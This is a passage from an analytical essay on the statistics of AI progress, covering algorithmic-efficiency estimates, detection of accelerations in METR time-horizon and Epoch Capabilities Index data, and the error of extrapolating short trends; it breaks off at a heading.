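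Published claims would be too high on average even if every baseline were fair, because researchers mostly publish successes. Suppose each new method truly saves a factor of 1.1, tests are typically off by a factor of 1.26, and researchers publish only measured gains of 1.4× or more. About 15% of the results would be published, and the average published gain would be about 1.6×.

Gains from several methods also can't simply be multiplied together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the effect of removing improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Multiplying the individual effects of four changes made since 2017 gave an expected gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33×. Starting from an LSTM, an older architecture, the expected gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Another way of analyzing the same training runs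 gives measured gains of 2.7× and 5.9×, respectively, which are still below the expected gains.

Gundlach and his co-authors suggest an analogy with cars. A modern car would run very badly with a Ford Model T engine, perhaps worse than the Model T itself, because its other parts don't suit the old engine. Removing one part from a well-adjusted system can therefore make that part look more valuable than it was when engineers first added it.

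### Counting steps instead of models

Small experiments can also make a method look less important than it is. The optimizers' advantage shrank as models grew, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, or prediction error, C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer is therefore proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its compute advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger. A transformer without the four later changes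 had an exponent of 0.089, so those changes raised the exponent only slightly.

Chinchilla rebalancing is a second improvement that matters more at larger scale. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, the study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute developers would need if they followed the older advice instead of the newer. They did not show that developers had followed the older advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

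Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, the gains since 2012 are as follows:

| Source of the gain | Compute saving | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total, equivalent to 2.1× per year, falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×. The paper suggests that better data, errors in the extrapolation or innovations it didn't test could explain the gap.

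In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute, and that the pattern might change over that distance. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Over eleven years, however, that is a range of only 1.8× to 2.6× per year. The paper's main conclusion is even less sensitive, because the two large steps account for most of the gain across that whole range.

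Gains that grow with scale also make it harder to say what a rate measures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then trained larger and larger transformers until 2025 without changing the algorithm. A study that used LSTMs as its reference would still find that efficiency improved every year. Gundlach and colleagues quantify a similar case, in which the same series of models gains 63% a year relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to ordinary transformers. If compute stopped growing, the measured gain relative to LSTMs would stop too.

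If a few large steps produced most of the progress, the number of steps limits how well we can know the rate. Suppose that steps arrive at random, with N expected over the period, and that each lowers the required compute by m orders of magnitude on average. The standard deviation of the step sizes is c times their mean. The expected total is then N·m and its variance is N·m²·(1 + c²), where the 1 comes from luck in the number of steps and the c² from luck in their sizes. Dividing the standard deviation by the expected total gives the relative error of the rate:

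relative error = √((1 + c²)/N)

The next table uses c = 1 and a rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year. The range extends one standard error to either side, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

| Steps | Relative error | Range for a rate of 3.2× per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1× to 10× |
| 8 | 50% | 1.8× to 5.6× |
| 32 | 25% | 2.4× to 4.2× |

This is another form of the random walk with drift, since the size and frequency of the steps determine how large the yearly shocks are. The illustrative shock of 0.3 orders of magnitude used for that model corresponds to five or six steps a year when c = 1. If important steps are rarer, the intervals calculated with that shock are too narrow.

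We can estimate the relative error from past steps by measuring each step's size as the logarithm of its gain, then dividing the square root of the sum of the squared sizes by the sum of the sizes. The gains in Gundlach and colleagues' table give a relative error of 74%, mostly because of the transformer. Their rate of 2.1× per year then ranges from 1.2× to 3.6×, again within one standard error. Data on more models from the same eleven years would measure those steps more accurately, but would not show how often such steps occur.

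Large steps also seem to be rare in other areas of computing. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them.

Recent AI progress may consist of many more steps than the two largest in Gundlach's account. The experiments did not test changes in training data, and Ho thinks data explains much of the recent improvement. He notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, a rise that is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale. Amodei says that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×.

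Amodei doesn't say how common each size is. If seven of every ten improvements were small, two were medium and one was large, c would be about 1.3 and ten steps would give a relative error of about 50%, mostly because of the occasional large improvement. Together the ten steps would save a factor of about 140, which is three and a half years of progress at 4× per year. Even after that time, the range within one standard error would be 2× to 8× per year.

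### When a single result is informative

One result can show what is possible. If a developer publishes a model and its training recipe, and others reproduce it, then the capability takes no more compute than that recipe uses. For a government choosing a compute threshold, that upper limit may matter more than the rate. For example, Andrej Karpathy's openly available program nanochat trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73, while OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000.

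The 600-fold fall in cost is firm evidence that a model like GPT-2 has become very cheap to train, but only part of the fall comes from software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the gains in algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and together they imply about 1.7× per year over seven years. DeepSeek-V3 was harder to verify because, as Amodei notes, outsiders could check the model's size but not how much data DeepSeek had used to train it.

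A single result can also be large enough to be evidence against the old trend. Suppose the trend is known to be 3.2× per year, and both the yearly shocks and the measurement errors are 0.3 orders of magnitude, as in the earlier examples. A comparison between two models a year apart then has a standard error of 0.52 orders of magnitude, and 95% of such comparisons would show a factor between 0.3× and 33×. A saving above 33× would be evidence against the trend. If people noticed the result only because it was the most striking of twenty, the threshold would be about 120×. Neither DeepSeek-V3's saving nor any of the optimizer gains comes close to these thresholds. A result above them would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was a large one-time jump or a faster rate.

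To infer a rate from one breakthrough, we need to know what produced the gain and whether developers can repeat it. In mixed-integer programming, mathematicians had published powerful techniques since the 1950s, but commercial solvers made little use of them until 1998. Bixby labels that year's improvement "Mined Theoretical Backlog". The software got much better at once because developers adopted decades of existing research, which they could do only once. Anyone who had projected that year's gain forward would have overestimated later progress.

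Other mechanisms do imply further gains. If the transformer's advantage grows by about 2.4× with every tenfold increase in compute, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM should keep rising as developers scale up. In explaining R1, Amodei expected companies to raise spending on reasoning training from around $1 million to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He expected that, as spending rose, several companies would no longer be able to build a good reasoning model cheaply.

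## How much evidence shows that the rate has changed?

Anyone who claims that AI progress has sped up is comparing the rates before and after some date. Each rate is estimated from only part of the data, so a change is much harder to measure than the average rate over the whole period.

### Comparing two halves of a series

If a researcher splits a series of evenly spaced models in the middle and fits a line to each half, the difference between the two slopes has four times the standard error of a single slope fitted to all the data. The standard error of a slope is about 3.5σ/(T√n), where T is the span and n is the number of points. Each half has half the span, which doubles the error, and half the points, which multiplies it by √2, so each half's slope has about 2.8 times the error of the single slope. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by √2 again.

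Over the same span, measuring the change in the rate takes 16 times as many models as measuring the average rate to the same precision. If developers keep releasing models at the same frequency, a series 2.5 times as long would also be enough.

Researchers often require the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. This makes no difference to the factor of four when the break is in the middle. If the break comes after a fraction f of the span, the general formula for lines that meet is

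SE(change) = SE(slope) / (2 · [f(1 − f)]^1.5)

| Position of the break | Error compared with a single slope | Models needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 4 times | 16 times as many |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 6.2 times | 38 times as many |
| Nine-tenths of the way through | 19 times | about 340 times as many |

Most public arguments about an acceleration concern the last few months, which puts them near the bottom of the table.

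With three models a year and noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, it takes about 2.5 years to tell a constant rate of 3.2× per year from a constant 10×. Detecting a change from 3.2× to 10× halfway through the period takes 6.3 years. If progress is a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the error in the estimated change is only twice the error in the average rate, but extra models do not reduce that error. Detecting the same change then takes almost 16 years.

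### The cost of searching for the date

These figures assume that researchers chose the date of the suspected change in advance. Usually, they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Even if the rate never changed, the data will appear to bend at some date by chance, and researchers who search this way will pick that date.

We can bound this effect for a long series with independent errors. If the researcher searches the middle 80% of the series for a break and uses the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a steady trend can produce a "significant" break up to 23% of the time instead of 5%. Keeping false alarms at 5% requires a threshold of about 2.6 standard errors. With that threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a real change, the researcher needs about 23 times as many models instead of 16 times as many.

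*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, shows how searching for the date of a change affects the evidence for it. The study tracks two measures of this judgement across frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5 and searches for the date at which each trend bends most. That date was 11 December 2025 for both measures, but the bend was clear for only one. For the other, the test statistic was 7.2. If the date had been chosen independently of the data and there were at least a dozen degrees of freedom, this would usually mean a p-value (the chance of seeing a bend at least this large in a steady trend) of 0.02 or less. After allowing for the search, the p-value was 0.12, and the study kept a single straight line for that measure.

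Even when a break is real, its date is uncertain, so an interval for the doubling time that holds the best date fixed would be too narrow. *TasteVal* included this uncertainty in its intervals by repeating the search for the date in each of 1,000 resampled datasets.

### The first signs in METR's data

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* raised the possibility that time horizons had begun to grow faster. According to Ho and colleagues, they had been doubling about every seven months, but from 2024 the doubling time seemed to be closer to four months. This suggestion was based on about six models.

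Epoch AI's later copy of METR's results lists five models from 2024 and early 2025 that set records at release. A line fitted to these five gives a doubling time of 5.0 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.5 months. The data at that point were therefore still compatible with the old doubling time of seven months.

By late November 2025, six more models had set records. All eleven together give an estimate of 4.6 months, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.3 months. The central estimate had barely moved, but the data now spanned 17 months instead of 8, and the old rate was outside the interval. This calculation still treats the errors as independent and ignores that people chose 2024 as the starting point after seeing the data.

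METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave new estimates from a revised set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These estimates are weaker evidence of steady acceleration than they seem, because the three periods overlap and each later start leaves fewer models and gives the newest ones more influence.

The 89-day doubling time is also well below the roughly 120 to 160 days that the eleven older results give, though the two calculations use slightly different models and starting dates. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, both sets of tasks imply a doubling about every 115 days. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the 2024 models, and the apparent size of the acceleration depends on the time horizons METR assigns to models that are now two years old.

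In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. This changes the trend little. If the newest model's horizon fell by 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93 days.

Part of the bend around the 2024 models could also come from the time-horizon scale rather than from the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines how the difficulty of METR's tasks rises with the time they take a human. It finds that the relationship changes shape, and concludes that jumps between about 2 and 30 minutes need a different interpretation from jumps elsewhere on the scale. The supposed turning point lies in this range, since the record horizon went from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

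One test of how firmly the data fix the date of the break is to remove a random fifth of METR's record-setting models, fit a bent line to the rest, and repeat this thousands of times. The median break falls in late April 2024, and half of the breaks fall between late February and early May. The distribution is skewed toward earlier dates, with 5% of breaks at the start of 2023 or earlier and 5% after mid-May 2024.

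This test makes the date look more certain than it is, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their models. For a well-behaved estimate, the true standard error is about twice the spread across the reduced datasets. Epoch AI instead puts the break in METR's series in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, between the two estimated dates.

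### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also looked for a break in the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them had the highest score so far when they came out. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates for these 17 models, fitting two lines that meet at each date. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, a speed-up of 1.85 times.

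To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the dataset and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the date:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

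The later slope is known fairly well. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and the range for its date covers 17 months.

The AIC and the BIC are standard scores that measure how well a model fits and subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. The bent line scores better on both, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. In resampled versions of the 17 points, it scored better about 90% of the time on the AIC and 80% on the BIC. However, both scores count the break date as one ordinary parameter, and choosing the date from thousands of candidates gives the line more freedom to fit the data than such a parameter would.

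We estimate from the published scores that the bent line reduces the squared error by about 42%. If someone had predicted the April 2024 break, the p-value would be about 0.007. Applying the same kind of bound as before, adjusted for the small sample, raises it to about 0.04. That is still evidence of a change, but it is no longer overwhelming, and it assumes independent errors and evenly spaced models.

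Only six of the 17 models came before the break, and four of those appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. Their scores are also very uncertain. The interval for Gopher, the first in the series, runs from 82 to 110, a range equal to almost two years of progress at the later rate. In the two years before the break, only GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 set records, and their scores differed by less than one point.

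A newer analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, divides the models by type instead of by date. Among record-setting models, scores rise by 14 points a year for the thirteen reasoning models and by 6 for the ten non-reasoning models. The published scores give 95% intervals of about 12.8 to 15.6 and 3.7 to 9.1 respectively, so the difference looks very clear.

The estimate of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, though, which came out almost a year before the other nine non-reasoning models and was about as capable as the next one released. Without GPT-4, the estimate is 10.8 points a year, with an interval of 9.7 to 11.8. The difference between the two groups then falls from about 8 points a year to about 3.4, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. The difference is still statistically significant if the errors are independent.

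GPT-4 was a real and very important model, so there is no good reason to discard it. But two histories fit the data about equally well. In one, progress was slow until 2024 and then doubled in speed. In the other, GPT-4 was an unusually good model that OpenAI released early, the rest of the field spent a year catching up, and the underlying pace changed much less.

One old model can influence other series this much too. *Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons for tasks that models complete without writing out their reasoning, and it tests the trend by dropping one model at a time. Removing GPT-3.5 makes the doubling time substantially longer and widens the error bars enough to include the original estimate.

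### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line can fit past data better than a straight one and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore tested curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

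For each measure, the report fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers first fitted each curve to data from only the early models and used it to predict the later ones. They then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

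On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward did clearly worse than curves that allow acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the report does not give one precise growth rate.

Developers now release models more often, which could have created a false appearance of acceleration. A recent month can contribute several data points, while a whole year of the early period contributes one or two. Epoch AI dealt with this partly by interpolating linearly between consecutive record-setting models to get a value for every day, so that each day has equal weight however many models came out. It also tried carrying the last record forward unchanged, and using only the main numbered releases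 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions.

Daily values correct the weighting but add no information. A year between two models becomes 365 points on a straight line, and a standard formula that treated them as independent would give a much too narrow interval. Epoch AI checked how stable the ranking of the curves was by removing blocks of consecutive days, each a tenth of the series, instead of single days.

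WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its data best. Models get five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change, and the result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

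The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress in them could have sped up while progress in other abilities did not.

### How often a detector raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an acceleration would show up by creating artificial data in which they knew the answer. A typical simulation had these steps:

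1. Generate 600 models over ten years, with capability rising by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and twice as fast afterwards. Add random noise, for example with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.
2. Generate 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at a constant rate throughout.
3. Give each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores too close to 0% or 100%.
4. Estimate capabilities from the scores alone, fit a bent line to the frontier models and find the best break date.
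5. Report an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set ratio.

The method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

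Two to three months is far shorter than the years in the earlier examples, partly because the simulated data are much less noisy. Noise of 0.05 units equals about one month of progress, compared with about seven months in the earlier examples. This noise level may be realistic for the index itself, since record-setting reasoning models also scatter around their ECI trend by about a month of progress. Estimates of training compute are much noisier, so a change in the rate of software progress would take longer to detect than a change in capabilities.

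The other reason is that the detector is too easily triggered. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two slopes, not on how uncertain they are, so a few good models at the end of a series can trigger it.

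An alarm from such a detector is therefore weak evidence. Even if the detector caught every real doubling, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. Someone who put the chance of a doubling at 20% before the alarm should raise it only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

On the real data, the same method found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This speed-up of 1.95 times fell just short of the threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection, although a ratio of 2.05 would have been nearly the same evidence. A rule based on the uncertainty of the ratio would be more useful than a fixed cut-off.

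### A change that depends on the window

A short series of prices can also easily appear to change pace. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of what developers charge for access to a model of constant capability. Prices also depend on hardware and profit margins, so the index is not a measure of software progress, but it has the same statistical problems.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the fall came in 2025, and the price rose slightly over the first seven months of 2026. That rise doesn't establish that the trend has ended, because the earlier decline came in steps when cheap, capable models entered the market, and two of the 18 months contributed half of it.

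Three months had especially large falls in the index. If such months arrive at random, at an average of three in 18 months, there is a 31% chance of seeing none in a given seven-month period. At the average rate of the remaining months, the index would fall by about 0.13 on a logarithmic scale in seven months. The measured change was +0.05, with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28. That interval includes a fall of 0.13, so the data do not show that the trend has stopped.

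Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses and the price of each token. On a logarithmic scale, this price rises by 0.79 a year with a seven-month regression window and falls by 0.48 a year with a 13-month window. The intervals for these changes are −0.16 to 1.75 and −1.45 to 0.62. Both include zero, so neither result establishes whether the price is rising or falling. The two series also cover different periods, because each can begin only once its first window is full. The seven-month series starts in September 2025 and the 13-month series in March 2026, which leaves only four monthly changes in the 13-month series.

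The underlying data were insufficient to answer the question anyway, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and Zhu applied them to all earlier months. The paper withdraws the per-task result of its first version and concludes that the data do not establish a decline.

The first version also falsely showed the decline in price per token accelerating. It included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Adding that month made the index fall by 0.73 a year on a logarithmic scale instead of 0.51. But the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. The extra decline came from the change of source, which occurred at the end of the series, where a single error has the most influence.

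### Does METR's series confirm Epoch AI's?

METR's time horizons and the ECI both seem to speed up in 2024, and people often treat this as independent confirmation. The two series use different tests and methods, so an error in one benchmark would probably not make both appear to accelerate.

But the two series cover mostly the same models. If GPT-4 was an unusually early success, or OpenAI happened to finish o1 sooner than expected, both series would bend for the same reason. Their agreement is good evidence that these models really had the capabilities they seemed to have, but much weaker evidence about whether the underlying pace changed or the developers were simply lucky. More measurements of the same models cannot settle that question.

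If the errors of two equally precise series have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of 2/(1 + ρ) independent series. That is 1.3 series at ρ = 0.5 and 1.1 at ρ = 0.8. Nobody has published the correlation between the errors of these two series. It can't be inferred from the close fit between the series, because any two series that rise steadily over the same years are strongly correlated.

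There is also less independent evidence than the number of published analyses suggests. The Rosetta Stone paper and all three of Epoch AI's analyses draw on closely related collections of benchmark scores. They show that the result holds under different methods, but it still rests on one sequence of about two dozen record-setting models.

Measured capabilities have probably risen faster since 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, but the evidence doesn't show whether the pace rose by a third or tripled.

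### Software or more compute?

Capabilities can rise faster even if software progress hasn't sped up. Epoch AI points out that several things changed at about the same time. Developers spent more on reinforcement learning, let models use more compute when answering, and trained them to produce long chains of reasoning.

One way to check whether software progress sped up is to calculate how fast training compute would otherwise have had to grow to explain the faster rise in capability. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. They estimate that each e-fold increase in compute raises capability by 0.168 units (their k), which implies that effective compute grew by about 8× per year before the break and 60× afterwards. If actual training compute grew by 5× per year throughout, software progress went from 1.6× to 12× per year. If software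 progress stayed at 1.6×, training compute would have had to grow by about 37× per year after the break.

The available estimates don't suggest such growth. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5, released almost two and a half years later, with 6.6 × 10^25. Both figures are uncertain, but even the lowest plausible value for GPT-4 and the highest for GPT-5 imply growth of less than 4× per year. More training compute therefore probably doesn't explain most of the acceleration.

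The 12× is not a reliable estimate of software progress either. It depends on a value of k from ordinary pre-training, and compute used for reinforcement learning may at first have raised capability much more than the same amount used for pre-training. Moving compute to a more productive use counts as better software, because the same total then produces a better model. But the gain would slow down once the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning had caught up, so part of the faster slope could be temporary.

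Compute used to answer questions is a bigger problem because training compute does not include it, so gains from longer reasoning appear as software progress. The ECI includes many scores from settings that use a lot of compute per answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. If compute per answer were held fixed, the trend since 2024 would probably be less steep, but the published series do not show by how much.

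The non-reasoning models give a rough indication of how much progress sped up without longer reasoning, since they don't spend extra compute on it. The nine record-setters from February 2024 to February 2025 improved by 10.8 points a year, faster than the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI found before the break. In Epoch AI's fits, the trend line for reasoning models started about 5 points above the non-reasoning line when the first of them arrived in September 2024, then rose by 14 points a year. The initial jump and the faster rise after it could come from longer reasoning, better training or both. The non-reasoning models' increase from 8.3 to 10.8 points a year must have another cause, unless it was only a recovery from the quiet year after GPT-4.

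## How far ahead can a short trend be carried?

A forecaster who extends a trend has to assume its shape as well as its rate. The data often don't determine the shape, because a bend too slight to notice in the record can become large soon after the record ends.

Suppose the logarithm of a capability follows a slightly curved path, and a researcher fits a straight line to T years of it. At x years from the middle of the record, the gap between the curve and the line is

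gap = q · (x² − T²/12)

where q measures how strongly the path bends. Half a span after the last data point, the gap is 12 times its typical size within the record. After a full span it is 29 times that size.

With 20 models and noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a researcher would usually miss a bend in the trend if the curve typically differed from a straight line by 0.1 orders of magnitude. If the record covers two years, the line and the curve would differ by a factor of about 17 one year after the record ends, and by a factor of about 800 two years after it ends.

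### Four curves for METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 re-analysis of METR's task results, finds this problem in time horizons. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, much as the ECI does with models and benchmarks. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. The re-analysis then fits four different curves for ability over time to the same results.

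The four curves predict left-out results about equally well, but they lead to very different dates:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
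| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The 125-year threshold comes from the forecasting group AI Futures, which associates it with an AI that could take over coding. The straight line and the quadratic curve give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon, and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. The author points out that the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known.

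The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before looking at the data, and then uses the data to narrow or shift that range. In this case the data hardly changed the range for the singularity date, so a date read off such a fit is roughly the one assumed at the start.

The data contain some information about the trend's shape, but the conclusion depends on which curves the researcher compares. The power law could have either accelerated or slowed down, and its best fit accelerates. But the saturating curve, which slows down, fits about as well as the others.

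METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. They expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. The author then refitted all four curves to the full data, and the differences in fit remained small. The full data have a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve fits well.

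There are two ways to define a horizon at 80% success. One uses a task of average difficulty for its length, and the other averages the success rate over all tasks of that length. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, the re-analysis gives about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's figure is 42 minutes. The author had claimed that METR used the first definition, but withdrew this after METR staff explained that their method is closer to the second.

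A statistician who works with METR offered a likely reason for the very low figure of 5 minutes. The human completion times for many long tasks are only estimates, and the re-analysis treats errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them.

Despite the 22-fold disagreement about the current level, using the lower figure delays both the one-month and the 125-year horizon by only 20 months on the straight line. An error in the level shifts the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, so the delay is the same however far ahead the trend is carried, but the effect of an error in the rate or the shape grows with distance.

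In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main researchers behind its time-horizon study says that people often overstate the precision of the measurements. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by its extrapolation to one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

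The note is much more cautious about longer horizons. AI Futures' forecast has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder, and changing it can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The effect is large because it compounds over many doublings. Going from five hours to 125 years of work takes about sixteen doublings, if a year has 2,000 working hours. At the re-analysis's estimate of the current pace, a constant 4.3 months per doubling, they would take under six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they would take about three years, and if each takes 10% more, about 13.

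At some point, the meaning of the forecast also becomes unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI completes a three-year project alone or with regular feedback from a manager, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

### How forecasts of past technologies turned out

Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple extrapolation would have worked for other technologies. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and beer, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

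For each technology, they went through the past year by year and made the forecasts that someone could have made at the time. For each forecast, they used only the latest six years of costs, averaged the five yearly changes, and assumed that costs would keep falling at that rate. This gave 6,391 forecasts, for one to 20 years ahead, which they could compare with actual costs.

If costs follow a random walk with drift, the expected squared error of a forecast is

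E[(error / K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the record and K̂ is the size of the yearly shocks as estimated from those changes. The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and a longer record does not reduce it. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. The factor in front corrects for having to estimate the shocks, and the formula only works for m above 3. With fewer changes, the estimated shocks are too often close to zero, and the average has no finite value.

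The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ = m. Beyond that point, error in the estimated rate contributes more than future shocks do. A forecaster with two years of data reaches this point two years into the forecast.

The next table applies the formula to software progress and gives the total saving in training compute with its 95% range. The illustrative values are the same as before, a measured rate of 3.2× per year and estimated yearly shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

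| Years ahead | Forecast saving | With 5 yearly changes | With 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2× | 0.4× to 26× | 0.7× to 14× |
| 2 | 10× | 0.4× to 250× | 1.2× to 85× |
| 5 | 320× | 0.7× to 140,000× | 8.5× to 12,000× |
| 10 | 100,000× | 2.7× to 3.6 billion× | 370× to 27 million× |

With five yearly changes, the range of a forecast for five years ahead includes software getting slightly worse. With twenty, the lower end of the range is a saving of 8.5×, but the upper end is still more than a thousand times the lower end.

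Errors in the real forecasts grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size, which Farmer and Lafond attribute to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. The ranges in the table should therefore be about 1.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The errors shrank when they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as the theory predicts for a constant underlying rate. They conclude that forecasters should use the longest record available.

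The test makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it would have been in practice, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster who picked technologies that looked promising early on would have included some that later stopped improving. Even among the 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than about 11 years ahead.

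Forecasters can also extrapolate from what drives progress instead of from time. Experience curves do this by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found them only slightly more accurate than extrapolating from time. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement would have given a forecaster little extra assurance.

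### Moore's five points

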